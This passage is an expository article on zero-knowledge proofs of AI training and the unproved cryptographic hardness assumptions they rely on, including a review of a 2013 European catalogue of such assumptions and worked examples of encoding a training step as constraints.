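# Cryptographic assumptions behind zero-knowledge proofs of AI training

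## Claims about training runs and the basic tools for proving them

A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic proof that an AI model resulted from a declared training procedure on particular data, without revealing the data or the numbers that make up the model. Cryptographers introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s and began applying them to machine learning in the 2020s. The guarantee holds only if certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve, which nobody has proved.

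A developer might say of a language model, "We trained it only on these licensed documents, with this code, for 100,000 steps." A publisher may want to check this because its books could be in the data without a licence. A customer may have paid for a model trained on approved sources. Neither can tell from the model itself. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dishonest provider could mix in unauthorised data, skip part of the training or ship a model built by hand, and its clients would have no way to notice. Regulators have an interest too. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites the EU AI Act as a setting where developers may have to give assurances about how they trained a model.

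An auditor who is given everything can check a training run by repeating it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that some audits do give the auditor the training data, then turns to the harder case, in which the auditor sees no data and has no reason to trust the developer. Developers usually refuse to share their files, for reasons of privacy and intellectual property, and repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original. A proof of training is meant for that situation. The training procedure still has to be public, because the verifier must know what it is checking, and *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* acknowledges that the procedure is often a trade secret.

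### What a training run consists of

A training run is a step-by-step computation that turns data, starting weights and settings into a trained model. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. They start out random or come from an existing model that the developer wants to adapt. The software generates all its "random" choices from a single number called the random seed, which therefore fixes the random starting weights and the order in which the documents come up.

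At each step the program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the current weights predict them, and computes the gradient: for every weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, turns the gradient into an update. In its simplest form the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, one of the settings (hyperparameters) that the developer chooses in advance. Many optimisers also carry a state from one step to the next, such as running averages of past gradients.

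Each step depends on the one before, so the developer's claim covers a long chain of calculations, all of which matter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists deviations that a proof should catch: using a document that the rules exclude, skipping or reordering updates, and changing a hyperparameter. Even two honest runs from the same seed can end in slightly different weights, because computers normally train models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently on different hardware and with different compilers. Melissaris and colleagues, who work with decision trees rather than neural networks, switched to fixed-point arithmetic, which gives the same result everywhere. Accuracy stayed within 1% of the standard version.

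### Fixing the data in advance: commitments

Before the developer can prove anything about "these licensed documents", it has to fix which documents it means. Otherwise it could pick them afterwards to suit the proof. The tool for this is the commitment, a short value that fixes hidden data, much as a sealed envelope fixes the letter inside. The developer takes the data $m$ and a random number $r$, computes

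$$c = \mathrm{Com}(m; r)$$

and publishes $c$. To open the commitment later, it reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can repeat the calculation. In *zkDL* (2023), an early system for neural networks, the developer commits to the training data, the labels and the starting weights before it proves anything about the training.

A commitment is hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about $m$. This requires the random number, because without it a publisher who suspected that the developer had trained on a particular collection of texts could compute the commitment to that collection and compare it with $c$. A commitment is binding if the developer cannot open $c$ to two different messages, for example to the licensed documents for the auditor and to something else for the proof.

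Short commitments cannot be absolutely binding. A value of a few dozen bytes can stand for terabytes of text, and there are vastly more possible collections of text than values of that length. Many collections must therefore share a value, so second openings exist, and binding means only that nobody can find one. A commitment also does not guarantee that the documents are genuine or licensed. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* explicitly excludes from its threat model a provider who forges the dataset before committing to it.

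### Proving without revealing

With the commitments public, the claim becomes a precise mathematical condition, which cryptographers call a relation. It connects a public statement to a witness, the secret values that make the statement true. Leaving out the seed and the settings, the relation that Melissaris and colleagues use has this form:

$$R = \{\,((C_M, C_D), (M, D, r, \rho)) : C_M = \mathrm{Com}(M; r),\ C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D; \rho),\ M = \mathrm{Train}(D)\,\}$$

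The statement consists of two commitments, $C_M$ to the model and $C_D$ to the data. The witness consists of the model $M$, the dataset $D$ and the random numbers $r$ and $\rho$ used in the commitments. The developer (the prover) must convince the auditor (the verifier) that it holds such a witness without revealing it.

A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that an honest developer, whose model did come from the committed data, can always convince the auditor. Soundness means that the auditor accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, which shrinks faster than any inverse power of the scheme's size parameter. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies soundness to a developer who also publishes a score for the committed model. The developer cannot swap in other weights, change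 the declared architecture or claim a score that the weights do not reach. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader term "computational integrity" for the assurance that a given output came from running a given program on a given input.

It may seem impossible to have soundness and zero knowledge together, and a textbook example helps. Suppose a prover knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and wants to keep the colouring secret. It shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of every country, and lets the verifier name one border. It then opens the two commitments on either side. The verifier sees two different colours, which after the shuffle are simply a random pair, and so learns nothing about the colouring. If no valid colouring exists, at least one of the map's $b$ borders must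 fail, and the verifier hits on it with probability at least $1/b$. After $kb$ rounds with fresh shuffles, a cheating prover survives with probability at most

$$(1 - 1/b)^{kb} \le e^{-k}$$

which for $k = 50$ is less than one in $10^{21}$. Both properties of the commitment are at work here. Binding stops the prover from changing colours once it has heard the question, and hiding protects the countries that stay closed. Published proofs of training use much more efficient techniques.

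Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator, a program that, without seeing the witness, produces conversations the verifier cannot tell from real ones. If the auditor could have generated the whole exchange alone, it cannot have learned anything about the data from it. *zkDL* uses this test in its security argument, with a simulator that learns whether the training was correct but has no access to the training data or the weights.

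### Proofs, arguments and knowledge

Strictly speaking, a proof is sound against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, while an argument is sound only against provers with limited computing power. *zkLLMPoT* requires soundness against efficient provers, so it is an argument. Any system that ties a large dataset to a short commitment is also an argument, because a prover with unlimited power could find a different dataset that matches the same commitment. Researchers use "proofs of training" for both, but the difference matters because a better algorithm can make an argument unsound.

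Soundness alone can also be too weak a guarantee. Some commitments, including the Pedersen commitment that *zkDL* uses, are perfectly hiding, which means that for any dataset there is a random number that would open a given commitment to it. The statement "these two values commit to a dataset and a model, and training on the dataset yields the model" is then true of every pair of values, including a pair that the developer made up without training anything. Soundness only rules out proofs of false statements, so it gives no assurance here that any training took place.

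The auditor needs knowledge soundness, the stronger property that whoever produces an accepted proof must possess a valid witness. Cryptographers define "possess" using an extractor, an efficient procedure that could recover the witness if allowed to run the prover's program, rewind it and give it new challenges. Nobody runs the extractor during an audit, but its existence shows that a prover who can answer the auditor's challenges has the dataset and the model.

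### Why the guarantees rest on unproved assumptions

A computational assumption is the unproved belief that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A typical example concerns the discrete-logarithm problem, which is to find $x$ given $g$ and $h = g^x$, where $g$ and $h$ belong to a group (a set of elements with a rule for multiplying them). Computing $g^x$ from $g$ and $x$ is easy, but for suitable groups nobody has published a way to find $x$ in reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

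No one has proved that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, because doing so would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous open question in computer science. Roughly speaking, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Anyone who receives a candidate $x$ can check it quickly by computing $g^x$, so if P equaled NP, discrete logarithms would be easy to compute. The same reasoning applies to practically every assumption that public-key cryptography uses.

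Experts disagree about how soon P ≠ NP will be proved. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, writing on 3 December 2026 in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects no proof in his lifetime from humans or machines, because it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm and the field has no good approach to doing so. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, written eight days earlier, feels that a proof "is not far", after AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture. A proof would not be enough to make cryptography secure, because it would show that some problems in NP are hard in their worst cases, whereas a commitment needs one particular problem to be hard on almost every randomly chosen instance. P = NP would not necessarily end cryptography either, since the algorithm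 might be too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

Assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a type of logical formula, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. The refutation has had no practical effect on solving 3-SAT so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts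 to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Other recent findings may be more relevant to deployed systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on 2 December 2026 US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat".

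Cryptographers cannot prove their assumptions, so they relate them to one another using reductions. A reduction proves that solving one problem would also solve another. For instance, the Diffie–Hellman problem asks for $g^{ab}$ given $g$, $g^a$ and $g^b$. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover $a$ from $g^a$ and raise $g^b$ to the power $a$ to get $g^{ab}$. So if the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, the discrete-logarithm problem must be hard too, and a scheme that assumes only that discrete logarithms are hard takes less risk than one that assumes the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard.

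Security proofs for commitments follow the same pattern. They show how to turn any efficient method of opening a commitment to two different values into an efficient algorithm for the underlying problem. A developer who could swap its documents after publishing $c$ could therefore also solve, for example, the discrete-logarithm problem. Confidence in the scheme rests on the belief that the underlying problem is hard, and if someone finds an efficient way to solve it, the proof no longer guarantees that the developer can't swap its documents.

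### What "128 bits of security" means

To decide how large a group a scheme needs, cryptographers estimate its security level. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about $2^{128}$ basic operations, or $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A machine performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need roughly eleven trillion years to finish. The security level is not the same as the length of a key. Groups built from points on elliptic curves need about $2^{256}$ elements to reach 128 bits of security, because the best general method for finding discrete logarithms takes a number of steps close to the square root of the group's size.

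The level reflects only known attacks, and it can fall when someone finds a better one. Confidence in the assumption can also drop while the level stays the same. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which underlie some newer encryption and signature standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that scaling the standards up in a certain way would add much less quantum security than experts had believed. It also found that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions in use.

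### Three questions about a list of assumptions

In January 2013 the European research network ECRYPT II published its "Final Report on Main Computational Assumptions in Cryptography", a catalogue with 128 numbered entries. It appeared a decade before *zkDL* and covers public-key cryptography in general. Do the assumptions in it support proofs of training? Are some claims about a training run impossible to prove because no entry covers them? Which of the assumptions would a quantum computer break?

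## The 2013 European catalogue of hard problems

Public-key cryptography, in which people publish one key and keep a matching key secret, began in the 1970s with a handful of hard problems. By the late 2000s researchers were adding new ones so fast that MAYA, a working group of the ECRYPT II network, set up a wiki to track them and invited outsiders to contribute. *Final Report on Main Computational Assumptions in Cryptography* (Benger, Bernhard et al., 2013) grew out of that wiki and was meant to cover every computational assumption used in public-key cryptography. Frederik Vercauteren of KU Leuven edited the report and was one of its 31 contributors.

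| Family | Entries | Count | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic primitives | 1–13 | 13 | Commitment scheme |
| Discrete logarithms | 14–48 | 35 | Find $x$ given $g$ and $g^x$ |
| Factoring | 49–77 | 29 | Find the prime factors of a large number |
| Product groups | 78–84 | 7 | Diffie–Hellman problems spread over two groups |
| Pairings | 85–93 | 9 | Diffie–Hellman problems in groups linked by a pairing |
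| Lattices | 94–108 | 15 | Find a shortest vector in a lattice |
| Miscellaneous | 109–128 | 20 | Solve a system of quadratic equations |

The 13 primitives are mostly tools, such as commitments, that cryptographers build from hard problems. The other 115 entries are the problems. Each follows a template: an exact definition, known reductions, the best known algorithm, uses in cryptography, history and references. Contributors left many of these fields blank, and entry 12, on commitments, breaks off mid-sentence.

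The total of 128 is only a rough count of distinct problems, because entry 41 is a special case of entry 23 and entry 82 stands for up to 16 different problems. The number is unrelated to 128-bit security. A problem did not have to be hard to be included. Entry 120 underlies an encryption scheme called Hidden Field Equations, and according to a note in the entry, the cryptographers Kipnis and Shamir had already solved the basic version. According to the introduction, at least one protocol uses each entry, but the history field of entry 27 reads "Never actually used in cryptography yet it seems".

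The catalogue lists problems that an attacker would have to solve, not statements that a developer could prove, so the lack of an entry on neural networks has no bearing on whether a developer can prove a claim about one. It does not rank the problems by safety, and it contains no theorem about what cryptographers can or cannot build.

### The discrete-logarithm entry and its neighbours

Entry 14, the discrete-logarithm problem (DLP), shows how the template works. It involves an element $g$ of prime order $r$, meaning that the powers of $g$ run through $r$ different elements before they repeat. Given one of those elements, $h$, the task is to find $x$ with $h = g^x$. In arithmetic modulo 23, for instance, 2 has order 11, and the discrete logarithm of 13 is 7, because $2^7 = 128$ leaves remainder 13 when divided by 23. Trying each exponent in turn works here, but it is infeasible when $r$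 has 77 digits.

The best general algorithm in the entry, Pollard's rho method, takes about $\sqrt{r}$ group operations. Faster "index calculus" methods work in some groups, including those built from finite fields (number systems with finitely many elements). The entry lists two signature schemes, Schnorr and DSA, as uses.

The reductions field connects the problem to others. The notation $A \le_P B$ means that anyone who can solve $B$ efficiently can also solve $A$ efficiently, so $A$ is no harder than $B$. Entry 14 contains three such statements:

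- $\mathrm{CDH} \le_P \mathrm{DLP}$, where CDH is the Diffie–Hellman problem of computing $g^{ab}$ from $g^a$ and $g^b$.
- $\mathrm{DLP} \le_P \mathrm{CDH}$, but only for someone who has certain extra information about the group.
- $\mathrm{FACTORING} \le_P \mathrm{DLP}$ in arithmetic modulo a composite number $N$. Someone who could compute discrete logarithms there could also factor $N$, so the two largest families are not entirely separate.

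Following these links from entry to entry shows that much of the catalogue depends on the hardness of two problems, discrete logarithms and factoring. An efficient algorithm for discrete logarithms would solve 27 of the other 34 problems in the discrete logarithm family. An efficient factoring algorithm would solve 25 of the other 28 in the factoring family, a few of them only for certain parameters.

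It does not follow that much of the catalogue is safe as long as those two problems are hard. Only three of the 27 entries state an equivalence with the discrete-logarithm problem itself. The rest could in principle be easy even if discrete logarithms are hard, and in some groups one of them is. The decision Diffie–Hellman problem (DDH, entry 18) asks whether a given $h$ equals $g^{ab}$. Suppose the group has a pairing $e$, a map that allows one multiplication on hidden exponents:

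$$e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^{ab}$$

Anyone can then compute $e(g^a, g^b)$ and compare it with $e(g, h)$. The two are equal exactly when $h = g^{ab}$, so DDH is easy in such a group, even if nobody knows how to compute discrete logarithms there.

Later researchers tried to replace the long list of group problems with a few strong assumptions that imply the others. *Towards a Classification of Non-interactive Computational Assumptions in Cyclic Groups* (Ghadafi and Groth, 2017) studies assumptions in which the attacker must compute a particular group element, and identifies two families that imply all the rest. *A Classification of Computational Assumptions in the Algebraic Group Model* (2020) goes further, but uses an idealised model in which the attacker may produce new group elements only by combining those it has received, and must reveal how. In that model, large families of assumptions, covering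 problems as different as entries 17 and 26, follow from the difficulty of finding $a$ given $g^a, g^{a^2}, \dots, g^{a^q}$. Some strong assumptions provably do not. A real attacker need not follow the model's restrictions, so these results offer less assurance than an ordinary reduction.

### Entries that matter for proofs of training

Entry 13 defines zero-knowledge protocols and distinguishes proofs from arguments. It requires soundness, but no entry defines knowledge soundness, the guarantee that the prover has the dataset and the model. The catalogue also has no entry for SNARKs or polynomial commitments. It is relevant to proofs of training mainly for the building blocks it covers.

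Two of these concern hash functions, which map data of any length to a value of fixed size. Entry 9 defines a family of hash functions as collision-resistant if no efficient algorithm, given a random member of the family, can find two different inputs with the same output. The entry mentions file integrity as a use, and committing to a training dataset is much the same task. Entry 8, the random oracle, is an idealised hash function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. No real program behaves this way, so cryptographers analyse a protocol as if it used a random oracle and then substitute an ordinary hash function. According to the entry, they do this mainly to turn interactive zero-knowledge protocols into non-interactive ones.

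Entry 29, the $l$-Strong Diffie–Hellman problem ($l$-SDH), gives the attacker a list of powers with a common secret $a$:

$$g^a,\ g^{a^2},\ \dots,\ g^{a^l}$$

The attacker must choose a number $w$ and find $g^{1/(a+w)}$. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover $a$ and solve the problem, but the catalogue records no reduction in the other direction. The contributors knew the problem from a short signature scheme, and some polynomial commitments also rely on it.

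Entry 98, the short integer solution problem (SIS), comes from lattices. The attacker receives a random matrix $A$ of whole numbers modulo a prime $q$ and must find a vector $v$ with

$$A v \equiv 0 \pmod q, \qquad \lVert v \rVert \le \beta$$

The entry omits the condition that $v$ be nonzero, without which the problem would be trivial. The reductions for SIS are unusually reassuring because, for suitable parameters, an efficient algorithm for random instances would also find short independent vectors in *every* lattice of a given dimension. Commitments need SIS to be hard on random instances, and this follows from the worst-case hardness of that lattice problem.

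Entry 109, the knowledge-of-exponent assumption (KEA1), is of a different type. An attacker who sees $g$ and $g^a$, but not $a$, outputs a pair $(C, Y)$ with $Y = C^a$. The obvious way is to choose $c$ and compute $C = g^c$ and $Y = (g^a)^c$. The assumption is that this is the only way, in the sense that every program that outputs such pairs has an extractor, a second program that receives the same inputs and outputs $c$. The entry's "use" field names an unrelated cryptosystem, which seems to have been copied from entry 110 by mistake. Kraiem, Isobe and colleagues (2019) note that cryptographers have since used assumptions of this kind mainly to build SNARKs.

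### Attempts to grade assumptions

A decade before the catalogue appeared, Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* proposed grading assumptions by how easily someone could demonstrate that they are false. Naor was concerned about circular reasoning, such as when a designer proves a new signature scheme secure under an assumption barely weaker than "this signature scheme is secure".

Naor's test is a public challenge in which the designer publishes one or more puzzles. If the assumption is false, someone must be able to solve the challenge with high probability, and the designer must be able to check the answer. The assumption's grade depends on how much work the challenge requires. Suppose the assumption is that no attack within a given time succeeds with probability above $\varepsilon$. It is efficiently falsifiable if the work of setting and checking the challenge grows polynomially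 with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and falsifiable if the work may grow with $1/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 40 and $1/\varepsilon$ is about a trillion. An assumption is only somewhat falsifiable if the designer may have to run the attacker's program to see whether it works.

Discrete logarithms get the best grade because an attacker can turn any instance into a random one. To find $x$ from $h = g^x$, the attacker picks a random $s$, computes $h g^s = g^{x+s}$, solves for $x+s$, and subtracts $s$. A method that works on one random instance in a thousand will therefore solve any given instance after about a thousand tries.

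Factoring gets the same grade, but publishing a single number to factor is not a good enough challenge, because an attacker who can factor only one number in a million will almost never be able to factor that one. Naor's solution is to publish a hash function $H$ and a target value $c$, and to accept any two primes $p$ and $q$ of the right length with $H(pq) = c$. Because $H$ is easy to invert, the attacker can list many numbers that hash to $c$ and look for one they can factor. The designer only has to check that $p$ and $q$ are prime, multiply them and compute one hash.

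The RSA problem, which asks for an $e$-th root modulo a composite number, is merely falsifiable, because Naor knew of no similar trick and had to publish about $1/\varepsilon$ puzzles. In a variant called Difference RSA, the attacker may first request solved examples of its choice. A fixed puzzle cannot supply these examples, so the designer has to run the attacker's program, which makes the assumption only somewhat falsifiable. The catalogue lists Difference RSA as entry 57 and cites Naor's paper for it, but leaves out his grades.

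The knowledge-of-exponent assumption fits none of the three classes. To refute it, a critic would have to show that no extractor exists for some program that outputs pairs $(C, C^a)$. Producing such a program is not enough, because an extractor for it may exist even if nobody has found one. Naor saw no way to turn this task into a puzzle, but he did not conclude that the assumption is false. He also conceded that his scheme does not account for how long experts have tried to break a problem, which is a major reason for trusting it, so factoring and a newly invented puzzle could get the same grade.

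By 2015 new assumptions were multiplying again, and many were hard to separate from the constructions that used them. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, warned that the lack of standards could damage the field's credibility. Building on Naor, they proposed a classification based on the principle that a hardness assumption should be independent of the cryptographic construction it supports. The discrete-logarithm problem easily satisfies this principle, since mathematicians can study it without knowing of any protocol. Entry 120 of the catalogue violates it by asking the attacker to recover the secret key of one particular cryptosystem from its public key, so assuming the problem is hard amounts to assuming that nobody can break that cryptosystem in the most direct way.

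In *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, Barak (2017) grouped hard problems by their underlying ideas and found only two well-studied families for public-key encryption: algebraic problems, such as factoring and discrete logarithms, and geometric problems about lattices and error-correcting codes. The algebraic family includes all the problems the catalogue lists under discrete logarithms, factoring, product groups and pairings, so it accounts for at least 80 of the 115. Barak admits that such groupings are subjective, but they show that the length of the list offers little reassurance.

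The shortage of independent ideas affects encryption more than proofs. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs need only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Barak lists many unrelated candidates for such functions, including practical hash functions and the problem of finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

### What the catalogue lacks and what came later

Some of the catalogue's statements are now out of date. Entry 9 lists SHA-1 as a practical collision-resistant hash function, with no known collisions although attacks had weakened it. In 2017 researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google published two different files with the same SHA-1 value. The abstract assumption in entry 9 still stands because it does not depend on any single function, but commitments that relied on SHA-1 were no longer guaranteed to be binding. The discrete-logarithm entry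 is also dated. Barak reports much faster algorithms for finite fields of small characteristic (those built on small primes such as 2), with running times only slightly above polynomial.

The catalogue's contents list has no problems about isogenies, which are algebraic maps between elliptic curves, although Barak traces encryption proposals based on them to 2006. It also has no entry named Ring-LWE or Module-SIS. These are versions of the lattice problems LWE and SIS with extra algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and computation faster. Ring-LWE was already a few years old in 2013. The two entries on ideal lattices, 107 and 108, are related to these problems, and 108 is a structured version of SIS.

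No organisation appears to have published a successor to the whole catalogue, but several projects cover parts of it. Hoover maintains *Cryptology City*, a wiki with a directory of common assumptions. Vercauteren, the catalogue's editor, co-wrote *SoK* (Bootland, Castryck and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on LWE, SIS and related problems. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) announced a software library that estimates how much computation the best known attacks need. The library initially covered six assumptions, including the difficulty of solving quadratic equations in many variables, which is entry 110 in the catalogue.

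*SIS with Hints Zoo* is the closest thing to a graded list of hard problems, but it covers only new versions of SIS in which the attacker receives extra information. It labels a problem "BROKEN" if the site's maintainer knows of an attack and "STANDARD" if a reduction from an ordinary assumption covers useful parameters. Not every problem on the list has such a reduction. *Hardness of hinted ISIS from the space-time hardness of lattice problems* (Albrecht, Lai and Postlethwaite, 2026) begins to base the hardness of some of these problems on lattice problems without hints, using an existing conjecture about how much time and memory those problems require.

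## What a proof of training states, how it is built and what it costs

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave proofs of training a formal definition. Their relation resembles the one that Melissaris and colleagues use, but it also includes the learning algorithm $L$ and its random choices $\rho$:

$$R = \{\,((L, c_D, c_M),\ (D, \rho, M, r, s)) : c_D = \mathrm{Com}(D, \rho;\, r),\ c_M = \mathrm{Com}(M;\, s),\ M = L(D, \rho)\,\}$$

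Here $c_D$ fixes the dataset and the random choices, $c_M$ fixes the model, and $r$ and $s$ are the random numbers used in the commitments. The public description of $L$ includes the model's architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. A developer who controls the random choices could train with thousands of seeds and keep the model it prefers. Garg and colleagues note that the auditor can supply the randomness instead. They also require the proof's length to grow more slowly than the training's running time, which rules out some fast techniques whose proofs are as long as the computation.

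Since training is a chain of steps, the condition $M = L(D, \rho)$ stands for a long list of smaller conditions:

$$w_{t+1} = \mathrm{Step}(w_t, B_t) \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1, \qquad w_T = M$$

Here $w_t$ again denotes the weights, and $B_t$ is the batch used in step $t$. The witness contains all the intermediate weights and every number computed in getting from one set of weights to the next. The quantity of these numbers accounts for most of the computing resources that a proof of training needs.

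### Three kinds of statement

Some systems follow this relation closely and prove that the developer executed every update step correctly. The claim "we trained it only on these licensed documents, with this code, for 100,000 steps" needs such a proof, because a single altered step could train the model on an unlicensed book.

Other systems prove that the training had a particular property. The usual example is differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much influence on the finished model. Developers achieve it by changing the gradient step. They shrink, or "clip", each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$ and add random noise $z$ before averaging over the $B$ examples in the batch:

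$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\big(1,\ C/\lVert g_i \rVert\big) + z\Big)$$

The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) describes proofs that show, step by step, that the developer clipped the gradients and added the declared noise. A hospital could use such a proof to convince patients that its model will not reveal their records.

A third group of proofs concerns only the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT*, which appeared in October 2026, the auditor first chooses a scoring function $\mathcal{L}$ and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to its weights $\theta$. Only then does the auditor pick the test texts $S$, so the developer cannot tune the weights to the test. The developer runs the model $f_\theta$ on the texts and proves that the score is

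$$v = \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(S))$$

The default score is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next word. An auditor could test fairness by comparing the losses on texts about two groups of people. A publisher could ask for the loss on a passage from one of its books, because an unusually low value suggests, but does not prove, that the model has memorised the passage.

The relation in *zkLLMPoT* contains neither the training data nor the training algorithm, so the proof does not show how the developer trained the model. A model stolen from a competitor would also pass. Garg and colleagues raised a similar objection to Ligero++, an earlier system that could prove that a simple linear model fitted its data well but not that anyone had trained it honestly. They argued that fairness and privacy often depend on the training procedure, which a good score does not reveal. The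 advantage of proving only a score is that the computation needed for the proof does not depend on the number of training steps.

### One training step as equations

To prove that a step is correct, the developer first writes it as equations. For example, a model might make predictions by multiplying its input by a single weight, $w = 3$. The training example has input $x = 2$ and target $y = 10$. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, and the learning rate is $1/8$.

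The model predicts $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, which is 4 too low. The gradient of the loss is $(wx - y)\,x = (-4) \cdot 2 = -8$, so the new weight is

$$w' = 3 - \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot (-8) = 4$$

With the new weight the model predicts 8, which is closer to the target. The whole step fits into four equations, or constraints:

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = ex, \qquad 8w' = 8w - g$$

The last one is the update rule multiplied by 8, which removes the fraction. Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. With the prime 97, for example, $-4$ becomes 93 and $-8$ becomes 89, and the four constraints still hold:

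- $p = 3 \cdot 2 = 6$
- $e = 6 - 10 = -4 \equiv 93$
- $g = 93 \cdot 2 = 186 \equiv 89$, because $186 - 97 = 89$
- $8w' = 8 \cdot 4 = 32$, and $8w - g = 24 - 89 = -65 \equiv 32$

If the developer claimed the new weight was 5, the left side of the last constraint would be 40 instead of 32, and the check would fail. In a real proof, the weight, the example and all intermediate values stay hidden, and the prime has dozens of digits. Neural networks produce the same kind of constraints, with large matrices in place of single numbers.

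### Rounding and non-linear functions

The example gives a whole-number weight because the gradient is divisible by 8. If the input had been $x = 1$, the gradient would have been $-7$ and the new weight $31/8 = 3.875$. Modulo 97, however, the equation $8w' = 31$ has the solution $w' = 16$, because $8 \cdot 16 = 128 \equiv 31$. The value 16 therefore satisfies all the constraints, even though it is far from 3.875.

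Proof systems avoid this problem with fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. With a unit of 0.01, the numbers 1.25 and 0.50 become 125 and 50. Their product, 6,250, is in units of 0.0001, so the program has to divide by 100 and drop the remainder to get back to hundredths. The developer proves that it did so correctly by supplying a quotient $k$ and a remainder $r$ with

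$$6250 = 100k + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 100$$

The only correct values are $k = 62$ and $r = 50$. Without a limit on $r$, the developer could choose almost any quotient and adjust the remainder to match. The developer must also prove that $k$ lies in a suitable range, or it could exploit the wrap-around at the prime. These range checks accompany the multiplications throughout the training run, and Garg and colleagues name them as one of the main reasons general-purpose SNARKs are so slow at proving training. The prime must also be large enough that no honestly computed value wraps around. Garg and colleagues use a 128-bit prime, and moving the training to such large numbers made it more than ten times slower even without a proof.

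Neural networks also need non-linear functions between their layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It has no convenient formula using only addition and multiplication, so many systems use a lookup argument, in which the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table of every allowed input and its correct output.

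A lookup argument does not compare the pairs one by one. The auditor picks a random number that compresses each input-output pair into a single value. Call the values that the developer used $s_1, \dots, s_D$ and those in the table $t_1, \dots, t_N$. The developer states how often it used each table entry, $m_j$ times for entry $j$. The auditor then picks another random number $\beta$ and checks that

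$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

If the developer used 5 twice and 7 once, the left side is $2/(\beta+5) + 1/(\beta+7)$, and the right side matches when the table contains 5 and 7. A forbidden value, such as 6, would add $1/(\beta+6)$ to the left side, and no choice of counts could reproduce that term on the right, except for a few unlucky values of $\beta$. The auditor must know the table because, as *zkLLMPoT* points out, a developer who could choose the table could also choose the function.

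Some functions would need lookup tables too large to build. One is the exponential function, which language models use in softmax to turn a list of scores into probabilities. *zkLLMPoT* splits the input of the exponential into several digits, looks up each digit in a small table and multiplies the results, which works because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$. Softmax still takes 56–64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

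There are alternatives to tables. For each input $z$ of a ReLU, *zkDL* has the developer supply the absolute value $|z|$ and a sign bit $s$, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The output is then $s \cdot |z|$, and the same bit determines whether the gradient passes back through the function. Garg and colleagues replaced the smooth S-shaped curve of logistic regression with three straight segments. Their proof therefore covers a slightly different training algorithm from the textbook one, although they cite earlier work in which such changes hardly affected accuracy.

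### Checking huge sums with a few random questions

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. Xia and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model once over 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes on the order of $10^{13}$ multiplications and additions. An auditor cannot repeat them all, but the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets the auditor check these sums of products by asking a few random questions.

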